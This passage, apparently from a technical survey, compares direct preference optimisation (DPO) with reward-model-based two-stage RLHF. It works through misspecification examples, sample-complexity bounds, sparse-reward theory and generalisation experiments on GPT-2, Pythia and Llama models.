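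If the two networks are limited in different ways, either method can score higher, sometimes by luck. In one example, the reward model can express only a single, wrong reward function, which happens to steer the generator away from C, so the two-stage method scores 0.73 and DPO 0.67. In another, the reward model ranks the responses correctly but doubles the gap between good and bad. The second stage then moves the generator further than the true reward justifies, and the two-stage method scores about five millionths of a point below DPO. This proves that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a better result, but the difference is too small to be a practical reason to choose DPO.

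### Tests of the four cases on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also looked for these patterns in GPT-2-large, a real network with 774 million parameters. They first trained it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about the safety of chatbot replies. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness in place of a human judge, so the true reward was known. They then trained on 10,000 prompts, with three random seeds for each experiment.

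To make the generator too limited, they froze the first half of its layers. They used the judge itself as an adequate reward model. For a limited one, they took a copy of GPT-2-large and trained only its last block and a final layer that outputs the score, using preference pairs.

Both the two-stage method and online DPO had advantages in this comparison that no developer has. Online DPO received the judge's exact preference probabilities for each new pair, which amounts to unlimited labels. The second stage of the two-stage method replaced PPO with a simple regression that minimised the squared difference between the reward gap and the implicit-reward gap for two outputs of the current generator. On such pairs, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as that of the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty.

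The results matched the theory when only one network was limited. The two-stage method did better with the limited generator, and online DPO did better with the limited reward model. There was also a gap when both were limited, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

When both networks were adequate, the two-stage method was ahead, and its lead grew as the factor multiplying the rewards rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4. In theory, both methods have the same optimum here, so the lead reflects how training gets there. Large reward gaps are hard to distinguish from preference probabilities, because a gap of 4 corresponds to 98.2% and a gap of 8 to 99.97%. The regression avoids this problem by working with the gaps themselves.

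These tests support the reasons given for the four cases, but they used one small model and an artificial judge. They also provide little evidence about ordinary DPO on stored pairs, which a developer with few labels would normally use.

### An example in which DPO makes the generator worse

In the examples above, DPO at worst leaves the generator unchanged. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also move the generator in the wrong direction, even with unlimited labels and exact training.

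Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely.

With unlimited labels, the DPO loss equals, up to a constant, the sum over pairs of

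n · KL(true preference probability ‖ preference probability implied by the generator),

where n is the number of times that the pair occurs in the data. To see what each pair demands, compare the true reward gaps with the implicit ones:

- Response 1 should beat response 3 by 1, and the implicit gap is βθ.
- Response 2 should beat response 3 by 2, and the implicit gap is −βθ.
- Response 2 should beat response 1 by 1, and the implicit gap is −2βθ.

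With β = 10, these require θ to be 0.1, −0.2 and −0.05 respectively. No single value satisfies all three, so DPO fits a compromise that depends most on the most common comparison. If almost all of the data compare responses 1 and 3, θ ends up near 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the average reward is 0.367 + 2 × 0.301 = 0.97. The generator is more likely to produce the second-best response than the best one, and its average reward is lower than before training, although every label came from the true reward.

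The two-stage method, assuming that it has learned the true reward, maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. For small θ the average reward is about 1 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3. The quantity to maximise is therefore

1 − θ/3 − βθ²/3,

which is highest at θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05. The average reward there is 1.02. The table compares this with DPO on different mixtures of pairs.

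| Method and data | θ | Average reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Two-stage method | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

So the failure depends on a lopsided data set. If the pairs came from the reference model, all three comparisons would be equally common and DPO would do almost as well as the two-stage method. DPO moves the wrong way only when more than about 65% of the data compare responses 1 and 3, with the rest split evenly between the other two comparisons. But real data sets are often lopsided, since their pairs may come from other models or be filtered to keep only clear-cut differences.

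### The geometry, and a repair

The rewards for the three responses can be plotted as a point in space, with one axis per response. The true reward is the point (1, 2, 0). The implicit rewards that the generator can represent form a curve. Close to the reference model, this curve is almost a straight line through the origin in the direction (1, −1, 0). The true reward is not on that line. DPO projects it onto the line in a direction that depends on how often each pair of responses occurs, so the result can land on either side of the origin.

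The two-stage method also makes a projection, but it weights the responses by their probabilities under the reference model, and the mixture of pairs has no effect. A small change in θ moves probability only between responses 1 and 2, so adding the same amount to both of their rewards doesn't affect the second stage. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) differ by 1.5 on both of these responses, so they lead to the same generator. The point (−0.5, 0.5, 0) lies on the line, at θ = −0.05.

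The DPO loss has no term for that extra 1.5, which affects every comparison with response 3, so it can fit those comparisons only by moving θ. To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each labelled output. The offsets may vary only in ways that would not affect the second stage, so in this example responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. With offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and θ = −0.05, the totals are exactly 1, 2 and 0. Every comparison now fits perfectly, so it no longer matters which one is most common. The offsets are used only during training.

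AuxDPO adds two offsets per pair, or 4,000 for a set of 2,000 pairs. The constraint on these offsets is harder to apply in practice. It contains one equation for each trainable parameter and one unknown for each labelled output. A large generator with few labels has far more equations than unknowns, so typically only offsets of zero satisfy them all. When they train small adapters, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint exactly. For full models, they replace it with a penalty computed on each batch, and they also have to stop the offsets from shrinking to zero.

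They tested AuxDPO on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on right and wrong answers from the exam itself raised it to 46.6% and 52.0% on the questions held back for testing. In a further test of whether a model gave the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. (IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one of them.)

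AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable, where a fix for limited generators should help. But Gopalan and colleagues did not run the two-stage method in these experiments, so their results don't show whether AuxDPO matches it in practice.

### How well the conditions hold for large networks

A reward model for text can often express nearly the same rewards as the generator, because developers usually build both from the same network, though Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI system with a generator of 175 billion parameters and a reward model of 6 billion. The match is worse for images and sound, where there is no reason to expect a network that predicts noise to express the same functions as one that scores finished outputs. Diffusion-DPO also minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss rather than the loss itself, so the theorem would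 not apply even if the networks matched perfectly.

The assumption of exact optimisation is unrealistic mainly for the second stage, because reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from random samples and usually stops well short of the optimum. The four cases may therefore overstate how well the two-stage method works in practice.

Even a large generator cannot assign arbitrary probabilities to every possible reply, because a reply of only 20 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. But a network with billions of parameters can usually fit a few thousand labelled pairs. Its errors are then on outputs that nobody labelled, and they result more from a shortage of data than from limited capacity. Capacity matters more for developers who train only a small adapter, as many do to save memory.

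For their geometry, Gopalan and colleagues also assume a β much larger than the 0.1 common for text, but the preference reversal does not depend on this. When β = 0.1 and nearly all the data compare responses 1 and 3, DPO ends at θ = 10 and produces response 1 almost every time, for an average reward of 1. The two-stage method ends at about θ = −20 and produces response 2 almost every time, for an average reward of 2.

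Swamy and colleagues matched the conditions of their theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts, using the same starting network and the same preference pairs for the generator and the reward model, and DPO as the optimiser in both methods. The two-stage method still produced better summaries. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the reward is simpler to learn than the generator that maximises it. If so, the gap should vanish with unlimited data.

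### Why the choice of pairs still matters

If a model can represent the true reward, almost any selection of pairs will work, provided the comparisons link all the outputs. For example, unlimited labels on A against B and on B against C determine both reward gaps, which add up to the gap between A and C. If the model can't represent the true reward, the selection of pairs determines which errors remain in the fit. More labels on the same unbalanced selection only make the wrong answer more precise. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, θ converges to 0.1.

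Reward models can have the same problem. Suppose the reward model in that example could express only rewards of the form (s, −s, 0), while the generator was unrestricted. Fitted to comparisons of responses 1 and 3, the reward model would score the three responses 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the best response, response 2, last. The second stage would then optimise the generator for that ranking. The two-stage method avoids the failure in the original example only because its reward model is assumed to be correct.

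Shi and colleagues work out the ideal loss for training a reward model that a generator will later be optimised against. It is the squared error in the reward gap between two outputs, averaged over pairs drawn from the resulting generator. The usual logistic loss instead averages over whatever pairs the developers collected, and it gives less weight to errors on pairs with a large gap. An error of 0.1 in the gap changes the predicted preference by 2.5 percentage points when the two outputs are equally good, but by only about 0.45 points when their rewards differ by 3.

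Drawing new pairs from the current generator corrects the first difference. PILAF is designed to correct both by drawing pairs with large gaps more often. But its correction is accurate only while the fitted rewards are close to the true ones, and a misspecified model's rewards may never be that close.

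## Which method needs fewer preference pairs in theory?

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem holds for any number of pairs. One method can therefore need fewer pairs only if the reward model and the generator express different rewards, or if training optimizes for something other than the best fit. Theoretical studies of both possibilities, using simplified models, mostly favour the two-stage method, but their assumptions are hard to match to a project with 2,000 pairs.

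### Error bounds for linear rewards

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) describe every output by a list of features, which can be any numbers computed from the prompt and the output, such as the length of a reply or an activation in the last layer of a network. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and lies between 0 and 1. The generator is log-linear, meaning each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. Nika and colleagues assume that both forms are adequate for the task and that training finds the exact optimum. They ask how far the generator's average reward falls short of the highest possible average.

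With n preference pairs, the shortfall is of order

√(d_R/n) + D for the two-stage method, and

d_P/(βn) + D for DPO.

The term D is the reward given up because of the KL penalty. It is at most β times the KL divergence between the best possible generator and the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to produce any of 100 outputs and only one of them is best, that divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. D could then be as large as 0.46 when β = 0.1. Both bounds also contain a factor for coverage.

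Suppose that d_R = d_P = 100 and β = 0.1. Without D and the constant factors, the bounds are:

| Pairs | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The bounds cross at d_P²/(β²d_R) pairs, which is 10,000 here. Nika and colleagues conclude that the two-stage method seems better with few pairs and DPO with many.

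### Is the crossover real?

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the equivalence theorem. The DPO bound assumes that the generator's features can express every reward that the reward features can. If both sets have the same number of independent features, they express exactly the same rewards. The two methods then return the same generator from the same pairs, apart from technical limits on the size of the weights.

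The crossover arises because the proofs relate errors in the estimated weights to lost reward differently. In the two-stage proof, the generator's lost reward is proportional to the reward model's error. The DPO proof uses the fact that the objective is flat near its maximum, so the lost reward is proportional to the square of a small error. Both arguments work for either method, so when the features match, the smaller figure in each row of the table applies to both. Nika and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, but these come from different worst-case tasks and do not show a difference between the methods on any one task.

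*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also suggests that fitting a reward model does not in itself limit a developer to the slower 1/√n rate. For linear rewards and a fixed KL penalty, the paper cites a lower bound of order d/n on the shortfall when privacy is not a concern. Its own method fits a reward model first and, in one regime, comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound that accounts for privacy.

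### Choosing β

A developer can also lower β, which reduces D but increases DPO's error. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β of about √(d_P/n). With 100 features, this is 0.22 for 2,000 pairs and 0.05 for 40,000. DPO's error is then of order √(d_P/n), the same form as the two-stage error, so the comparison depends only on the number of features in each method. If the reward depends on 100 features and the generator on 1,000, DPO needs ten times as many pairs as the two-stage method for the same bound.

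Nika and colleagues add that the two-stage method can set β to zero, which removes D. This is risky in practice because it also removes the safeguard against reward hacking.

The DPO bound also requires a minimum number of pairs, which grows with the square of d_P if the data vary equally in every direction. Nika and colleagues remark that the two-stage method has the smaller error when there are fewer pairs than features, as is usual for language models. However, their DPO theorem may well not cover that case.

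They also consider a true reward that is not a weighted sum of the features. If the closest weighted sum is wrong by up to ε, the two-stage bound increases by 2ε, however many labels are collected. With ε = 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.1. DPO's bound increases by the smaller of 2ε and a term of order β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear generator and the ideal one. If the divergence stays bounded, a developer can make this term vanish by reducing β as the data grow. But the ideal generator's log-probabilities contain the reward divided by β, so a fixed error in the reward becomes a larger error in the log-probabilities as β falls. The divergence may then grow as fast as β shrinks, which would leave DPO with a permanent error too.

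### What a step-by-step generator has to learn

Shi and colleagues agree that the two methods need the same number of pairs when one set of features describes whole outputs. They find a difference only when they account for a language model generating one token at a time.

The best generator chooses each token with probability

π(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) · exp(q/β).

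For the last token, q is the reward of the finished output. For an earlier token, it is

q = β log (average of exp(q′/β)),

where q′ is the value of q for the following token and the average is over the reference model's choices of that token. The q of an early token therefore summarises the rewards of everything that might follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce it. Reinforcement learning calls this a value function.

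For example, suppose that a reply has two tokens and people care only about the second, which is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The first token is A or B, and the reference model chooses each half the time. It continues with a good token 90% of the time after A, but only 10% of the time after B. With β = 1, the values are

- q(A) = log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93
- q(B) = log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16

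The best generator therefore starts with A 68% of the time, although nobody cares about the first token itself.

A reward model for this task only has to learn that good second tokens are good. DPO also has to learn how often to choose A or B as the first token. The replies "A, good" and "B, good" have equal rewards, so their implicit rewards must also be equal. After B, the probability of a good token can rise as much as tenfold, but after A it can rise only from 90% to 100%. To keep the implicit rewards equal, the generator has to choose A more often than the reference model does. How much more often depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as on people's preferences.

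The same reasoning applies to denoising, though Shi and colleagues do not prove anything about that case. A diffusion model's early steps should lead to noisy images that are likely to become good ones, whereas a reward model scores only the finished image.

This affects how much data is needed if the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of the available features. The value function may depend on nearly all of them, because it mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour. Nika and colleagues had made a similar point about tasks with many steps, where the generator may need many parameters to represent the value function even when the reward is simple. They expected the two-stage method to do better in such cases.

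### A task with two tokens

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem with an artificial task. The generator outputs two tokens, a and b, and the true reward is

r(a,b) = β · [w · ψ(a) + first feature of ψ(a,b)].

Here ψ(a) is a list of d features of the first token, and w is a list of d weights, only k of which are non-zero. The first feature of ψ(a,b) is a feature of b plus v · ψ(a), where the weights v are dense (mostly non-zero). The reference model chooses b independently of a.

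The reward model only has to learn w, which is sparse, because v · ψ(a) is already part of one of its inputs. The generator has the same input when it generates b, but v · ψ(a) is the same for every possible b, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The generator therefore has to account for v · ψ(a) when it generates the first token, and this requires it to learn w + v, which is dense.

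To keep the proof manageable, every output in the preference data repeats its first token, so people compare "a, a" with "c, c". Both methods are also given the correct weights for the second token. What remains is a problem with one token and d unknown weights. Shi and colleagues measure the squared error in the reward gap between two outputs, averaged over the labelled pairs. The orders of magnitude are

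- k log d / n for a reward model that knows the reward is sparse
- d / n for DPO

Each label gives at most one bit of information, so fitting d independent weights takes a number of labels proportional to d. If only k weights are relevant, there is much less to estimate, and the factor log d comes from having to identify those weights. Shi and colleagues take the sparse rates from *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025).

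With d = 1,000 and k = 20, k log d is 138, so DPO's squared error is about 7 times the reward model's. Ignoring constants, 2,000 pairs give a squared error of 0.07 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO. DPO would need about 14,500 pairs to match the reward model.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least of order d² log d. That is about 6.9 million pairs for 1,000 features, and 2,000 pairs would be enough for only about 25 features. With fewer pairs, DPO's error is still guaranteed to be at most of order d/n, but there is no proof that it is that large. The separation is therefore proved only when preference data are plentiful relative to the number of features.

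The reward model's rate also depends on how developers train it. To achieve k log d / n, Shi and colleagues use an estimator that searches every possible set of k features. This is impossible in general, since there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 features from 1,000. A practical alternative adds an ℓ₁ penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Shi and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this version, √(k log d / n). It is smaller than d/n only when there are fewer than about 7,200 pairs, but the lower bound for DPO applies only from 6.9 million pairs, so the two bounds can't be used to show that the practical estimator is better than DPO at any number of pairs. Yao and colleagues prove a rate of k log d / n for the ℓ₁ penalty under an extra condition on the data, which would fill this gap.

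Developers usually fit reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, which uses neither the search nor the penalty. Its bound is d/n, the same as DPO's. Large networks may be biased towards simple functions without either one, but the theorem does not cover that.

The task is also asymmetric because the reward model in effect receives the dense weights v through its inputs, whereas the lower bound for DPO treats them as unknown. Yet a developer has the features and the reference model, which together determine v. A DPO estimator given v could subtract it and estimate the sparse w, as the reward model does. In a real language model, this would require calculating the value function separately, which is difficult, so DPO's disadvantage is still plausible. But that disadvantage comes from DPO's usual training procedure rather than a lack of information in the labels.

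Shi and colleagues also prove a result for the finished generator, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. The shortfall is at most of order √(dk log d / n) for the two-stage method and at least d²/n for DPO, though the DPO bound again holds only when n is at least of order d² log d. With 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant, the DPO bound starts at 6.9 million pairs and is the larger of the two only up to about 7.2 million, so the two-stage method's proved advantage covers a very narrow range. The range is probably narrow because the two-stage bound is loose. Like Nika and colleagues' bound, it depends on the error in the reward rather than the square of that error.

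All these figures ignore constant factors, which can be large. Yao and colleagues give an explicit bound for the exhaustive search, and its constant is about 1,300 when the scales of the weights, features and label noise are all set to 1. For 20 relevant features out of 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, the bound on the squared error is then about 50, although the limits on the weights already keep the error from exceeding 4. The bound drops below 4 only at about 25,000 pairs. The actual error could be far smaller than the bound, but a developer with 2,000 pairs can't use the theorem to predict it.

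Shi and colleagues say their theorems do not directly extend to outputs of three or more tokens. They expect the reasoning about value functions to hold for longer outputs, which seems right because the formula for q applies at any length. But the size of the advantage could be quite different. A real language model also uses the same weights at every position in the text, while the two-token task has separate weights for each position.

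### How sparse are real rewards?

Yao and colleagues argue that people usually base decisions on a few factors. Someone choosing a smartphone may look at its price, camera and interface but ignore where it was made. According to Shi and colleagues, Yao and colleagues also found that a reward model fitted on a pre-trained language model's frozen features can work well with only 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights non-zero.

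This is less sparse than the 2% in the example above. The next table gives the reward model's theoretical advantage at 1,000 features, with constants dropped. The last column uses k log(d/k) / n, the sharper rate that Yao and colleagues prove.

| Share of features that matter | k | DPO error ÷ reward model error, using k log d | Using k log(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 4.2% | 42 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
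| 7.5% | 75 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

The choice of logarithm affects these ratios as much as the sparsity does, so none of them is a forecast. They suggest a moderate advantage, perhaps two- to sevenfold, if the rest of the theory applies.

The sparsity assumption may not hold in a new medium. The measured sparsity comes from the features of an existing reward model for text, which earlier training may already have arranged to suit preferences. Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. A reward that depends on one feature, such as whether a dancer's feet slide along the floor, becomes dense if the network spreads that information over hundreds of activations. Shi and colleagues mention low-rank structure as another kind of simplicity that a reward model might exploit, but they do not prove a separation for it.

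### Results from 2026 and a project with 2,000 pairs

More recent theory has refined the bounds but has not settled which method needs fewer pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for DPO that depend on which pairs are compared as well as how many. The bounds use a matrix that measures how well the labelled comparisons determine the parameters that affect the final generator. Two sets of 2,000 pairs can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for training the same generator. The paper does not analyse the two-stage method.

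*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, recommends a separate reward model when sample efficiency or robustness to misspecification is the main concern. It describes DPO as most attractive when the generator can represent people's preferences adequately. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a new way to train a generator against a reward model. It cites Shi and colleagues' work as motivation but calls the separation results "deliberately stylized" and does not claim that the two-stage method is always better.

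For a project with 2,000 pairs, the theorems give a reason to expect the two-stage method to need fewer labels, but only if the reward is simpler than the generator and the reward model's training takes advantage of that simplicity. The closest practical match is a reward model that keeps a pre-trained network frozen and fits a small number of weights on top, with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. A large reward model trained end to end on the same pairs has no such guarantee and may overfit, as Sheng and colleagues' model did on human motion.

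## Does a reward model learn more from the same few pairs?

A reward model trained on a few thousand preference pairs usually ranks new outputs more accurately than the implicit reward of a generator trained on the same pairs with DPO. The difference is clearest when the new outputs cover subjects similar to those in the training data but use different words. The implicit reward sometimes does better on unfamiliar subjects.

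Researchers can compare the two methods directly because both assign a score to any output. They train one copy of the same language model with each method, using the same pairs, and count how often each copy scores the preferred output higher in pairs that neither has seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The comparison leaves out the second stage of the two-stage method, so it measures only what each method has learned from the labels.

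### Training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues ran this comparison with training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the sizes that matter most when data are scarce. They again used PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for which of two chatbot replies is "better" and which is "safer". For each kind of label, they drew the training sets from 9,000 pairs and used 2,000 pairs for evaluation.

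Shi and colleagues started both methods from the same copy of GPT-2-large. They trained this network as it was for DPO, but for the reward model they first replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score. They generally trained for three passes over the data and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. After training, every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly.

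As the training sets shrank, the reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of label. This is the most direct evidence for a project with a few thousand pairs, but it comes from one small, old language model. Shi and colleagues also did little tuning, and they used the same learning rate for both methods, which may have favoured one of them. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO worked much better with a low learning rate, and they set it ten times lower for DPO than for their reward models.

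The reward models in this experiment also had no penalty to favour sparse solutions, so although the result agrees with the sparse-reward theorem, it does not test the theorem's explanation for the advantage.

### Ranking and selecting summaries

Swamy and colleagues had far more data in their summarisation experiments, where they trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on 92,900 pairs of summaries. DPO's implicit reward differs from a reward model because it is built from token probabilities and involves the reference model. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers added an intermediate score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities that a trained network gives to the summary's tokens, with no reference model.

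The reward model ranked unseen pairs most accurately, followed by the intermediate score and then the implicit reward. Building a score from token probabilities therefore reduces accuracy, and including the reference model reduces it further.

Swamy and colleagues then used the three scores for best-of-N selection. They sampled N summaries from a generator, kept the highest-scoring one, and had GPT-4o judge the selected summaries. This is a more demanding test because the summaries come from a new generator instead of the preference data. As N increased, the three scores ranked in the same order as before. The implicit reward could still pick out better summaries from the DPO generator's own samples, but a separate reward model did so more reliably.

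A reward model much smaller than the generator selected summaries almost as good as those chosen by a reward model of the generator's size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. A developer may therefore not need a large reward model. However, this test could understate the benefit of size, because the summaries were sampled at a low temperature, which makes them similar to one another and gives any reward model less variety to choose from.

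These results come from over 90,000 pairs, so they also suggest that the reward model's lead is not limited to small data sets. *RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark of diverse preferences, also found that reward models judged replies better than DPO generators built on the same underlying network. But even the strongest model in the benchmark picked the best of four replies only 49% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

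### New wording and new subjects

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of new data favour each score. They trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on only 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the general chat data set. They used three random seeds for each model, which gave 18 matched comparisons per test.

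Both methods ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly and reached about the same training loss, so any difference on new pairs reflects how well each method generalises.

Each test used 200 pairs. Some were ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, and others were the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated the replies. The rest covered maths and code, from RewardMATH and RewardBench, two collections for testing reward models. The table gives average accuracy and the number of comparisons each method won. Differences of less than one percentage point count as ties.

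| Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward | Wins for reward model | Wins for implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 |
| In French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 2 |
| In Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 0 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 13 |

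The reward model leads by about 11 points on ordinary chat pairs, or roughly 21 of the 200 pairs. The lead in French is only about six pairs, and all 18 comparisons use the same test pairs, so that result is less certain than the number of wins suggests.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. Both methods ranked about 97% of the unseen RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which cover the same subject in a different style, the reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Both scored close to 50% on chat, but on code the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the reward model 60.4%.

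It is still unclear why the implicit reward does so well on code. It also scored higher on RewardBench maths after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on maths (51.5%). Its success on subjects outside its preference data may therefore come more from abilities the language model already had than from the pairs themselves.

For most projects, the tests with familiar subjects matter more. A developer who collects preferences on customer-service replies will normally use the generator for customer service. There it will produce new wordings of familiar content, for which the reward model has the advantage.

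### Why the implicit reward depends on exact words

When a language model reads a prompt and a reply, it turns them into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which captures much of their meaning. A reward model multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step affects the score of an output that is not in the training data. If the representations stay fixed, training on a pair with preferred output y₁ and rejected output y₂ changes the score of a new output z in proportion to

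h(z) · (h(y₁) − h(y₂)),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them up. The score rises if z is closer in this sense to the preferred output than to the rejected one. The words in z matter only through its representation.

For example, suppose that people prefer the reply "yes" to "no", and that each reply is represented by two numbers: (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.8, 0.5) for "sure" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "never". The difference between "yes" and "no" is (2, 0), so the training step raises the score of "sure" in proportion to 1.6 and lowers that of "never" in proportion to 1.8. The reward model learns to rank "sure" above "never" even though neither word appeared in the training data.

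The implicit reward behaves differently because the generator's last layer has a separate set of weights for each token. Training on the same pair raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no", but it does not change the weights for "sure" and "never", so the gap between the implicit rewards of those two tokens stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token outputs and fixed representations, the implicit reward never gets above 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however long training continues. The reward model can do much better if the representations separate good outputs from bad ones.

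With longer outputs, training can even push the implicit reward in the wrong direction. Tokens that could fill the same position share a fixed total probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely. A reply that means the same as the preferred one may then get a lower implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues showed this with 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote short replies that agreed or disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to favour agreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts with the original replies. When the replies used different words, the reward models stayed at 100%, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to 2%, far below chance.

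The choice of words may have made this result more extreme. Both reworded agreeing replies begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing replies in the training data. An implicit reward that had learned to penalise "My" as an opening would get these pairs wrong. The failure would still come from relying on particular tokens, but other rewordings might produce a smaller drop. In the chat experiment, where the replies were longer and more varied, rewording reduced the implicit reward's accuracy only from 64.6% to 57.9%.

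Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations on an 8-billion-parameter model, and neither explained the pattern. It stayed much the same when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they used a reward model that averaged the representations at every token instead of using only the last one. The summarisation results support the main point, since the intermediate score had no reference model and was still less accurate than the reward model.

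The same problem could affect music and motion generators that predict tokens, because two similar sounds or movements may have different tokens. The argument does not apply directly to diffusion models, which have no competing tokens.

### Is judging simpler than generating?

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that the reward model has an advantage because judging outputs is simpler than generating them. They argue that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model therefore finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage only has to find the best generator for that reward. DPO has to search through all generators, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

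They prove that DPO would match the two-stage method if its search were limited to generators that are optimal for simple rewards and the networks could represent the solutions. But they know of no practical way to impose that limit without fitting a reward model first.

The hypothesis predicts that the two-stage method should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They compared ordinary DPO with a further round of online DPO, in which a reward model labelled new samples:

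- They asked for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. The further round improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written one. Judging by this standard requires knowing the human summary, and a generator that knew it could simply copy it. The further round brought no improvement.

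The further round had consistently helped with ordinary summaries, so both results match the prediction. The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROUGE-L is also hard for a reward model to learn. Any theory in which the two-stage method succeeds because its reward model is accurate would predict the same outcome.

Razin and colleagues reject one version of this explanation, which is that an implicit reward judges poorly because the same network also has to learn to generate good outputs. Suppose that a task has correct and incorrect answers, and that the implicit reward must put every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ. They prove that this is possible even if the generator's chance of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of no more than

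exp(δ/β).

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A generator that originally solved a problem once in a billion attempts could rank every answer correctly and still solve it fewer than three times in a billion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B both as a reward model and with DPO on 1,000 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid route through ten points. On 200 new pairs, DPO's implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the reward model was 98.0% accurate. The DPO model generated no valid routes when given one attempt per problem.

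An implicit reward can therefore judge well without being able to generate, so it doesn't have to learn both skills together. The experiment doesn't show how many examples each method needs, because both scores were nearly perfect after 1,000 pairs and one of them might have needed only 200. Razin and colleagues also accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and generating may explain why finished generators differ in quality. Most of the evidence from Swamy and colleagues concerns finished generators, so both explanations could be right about different things.

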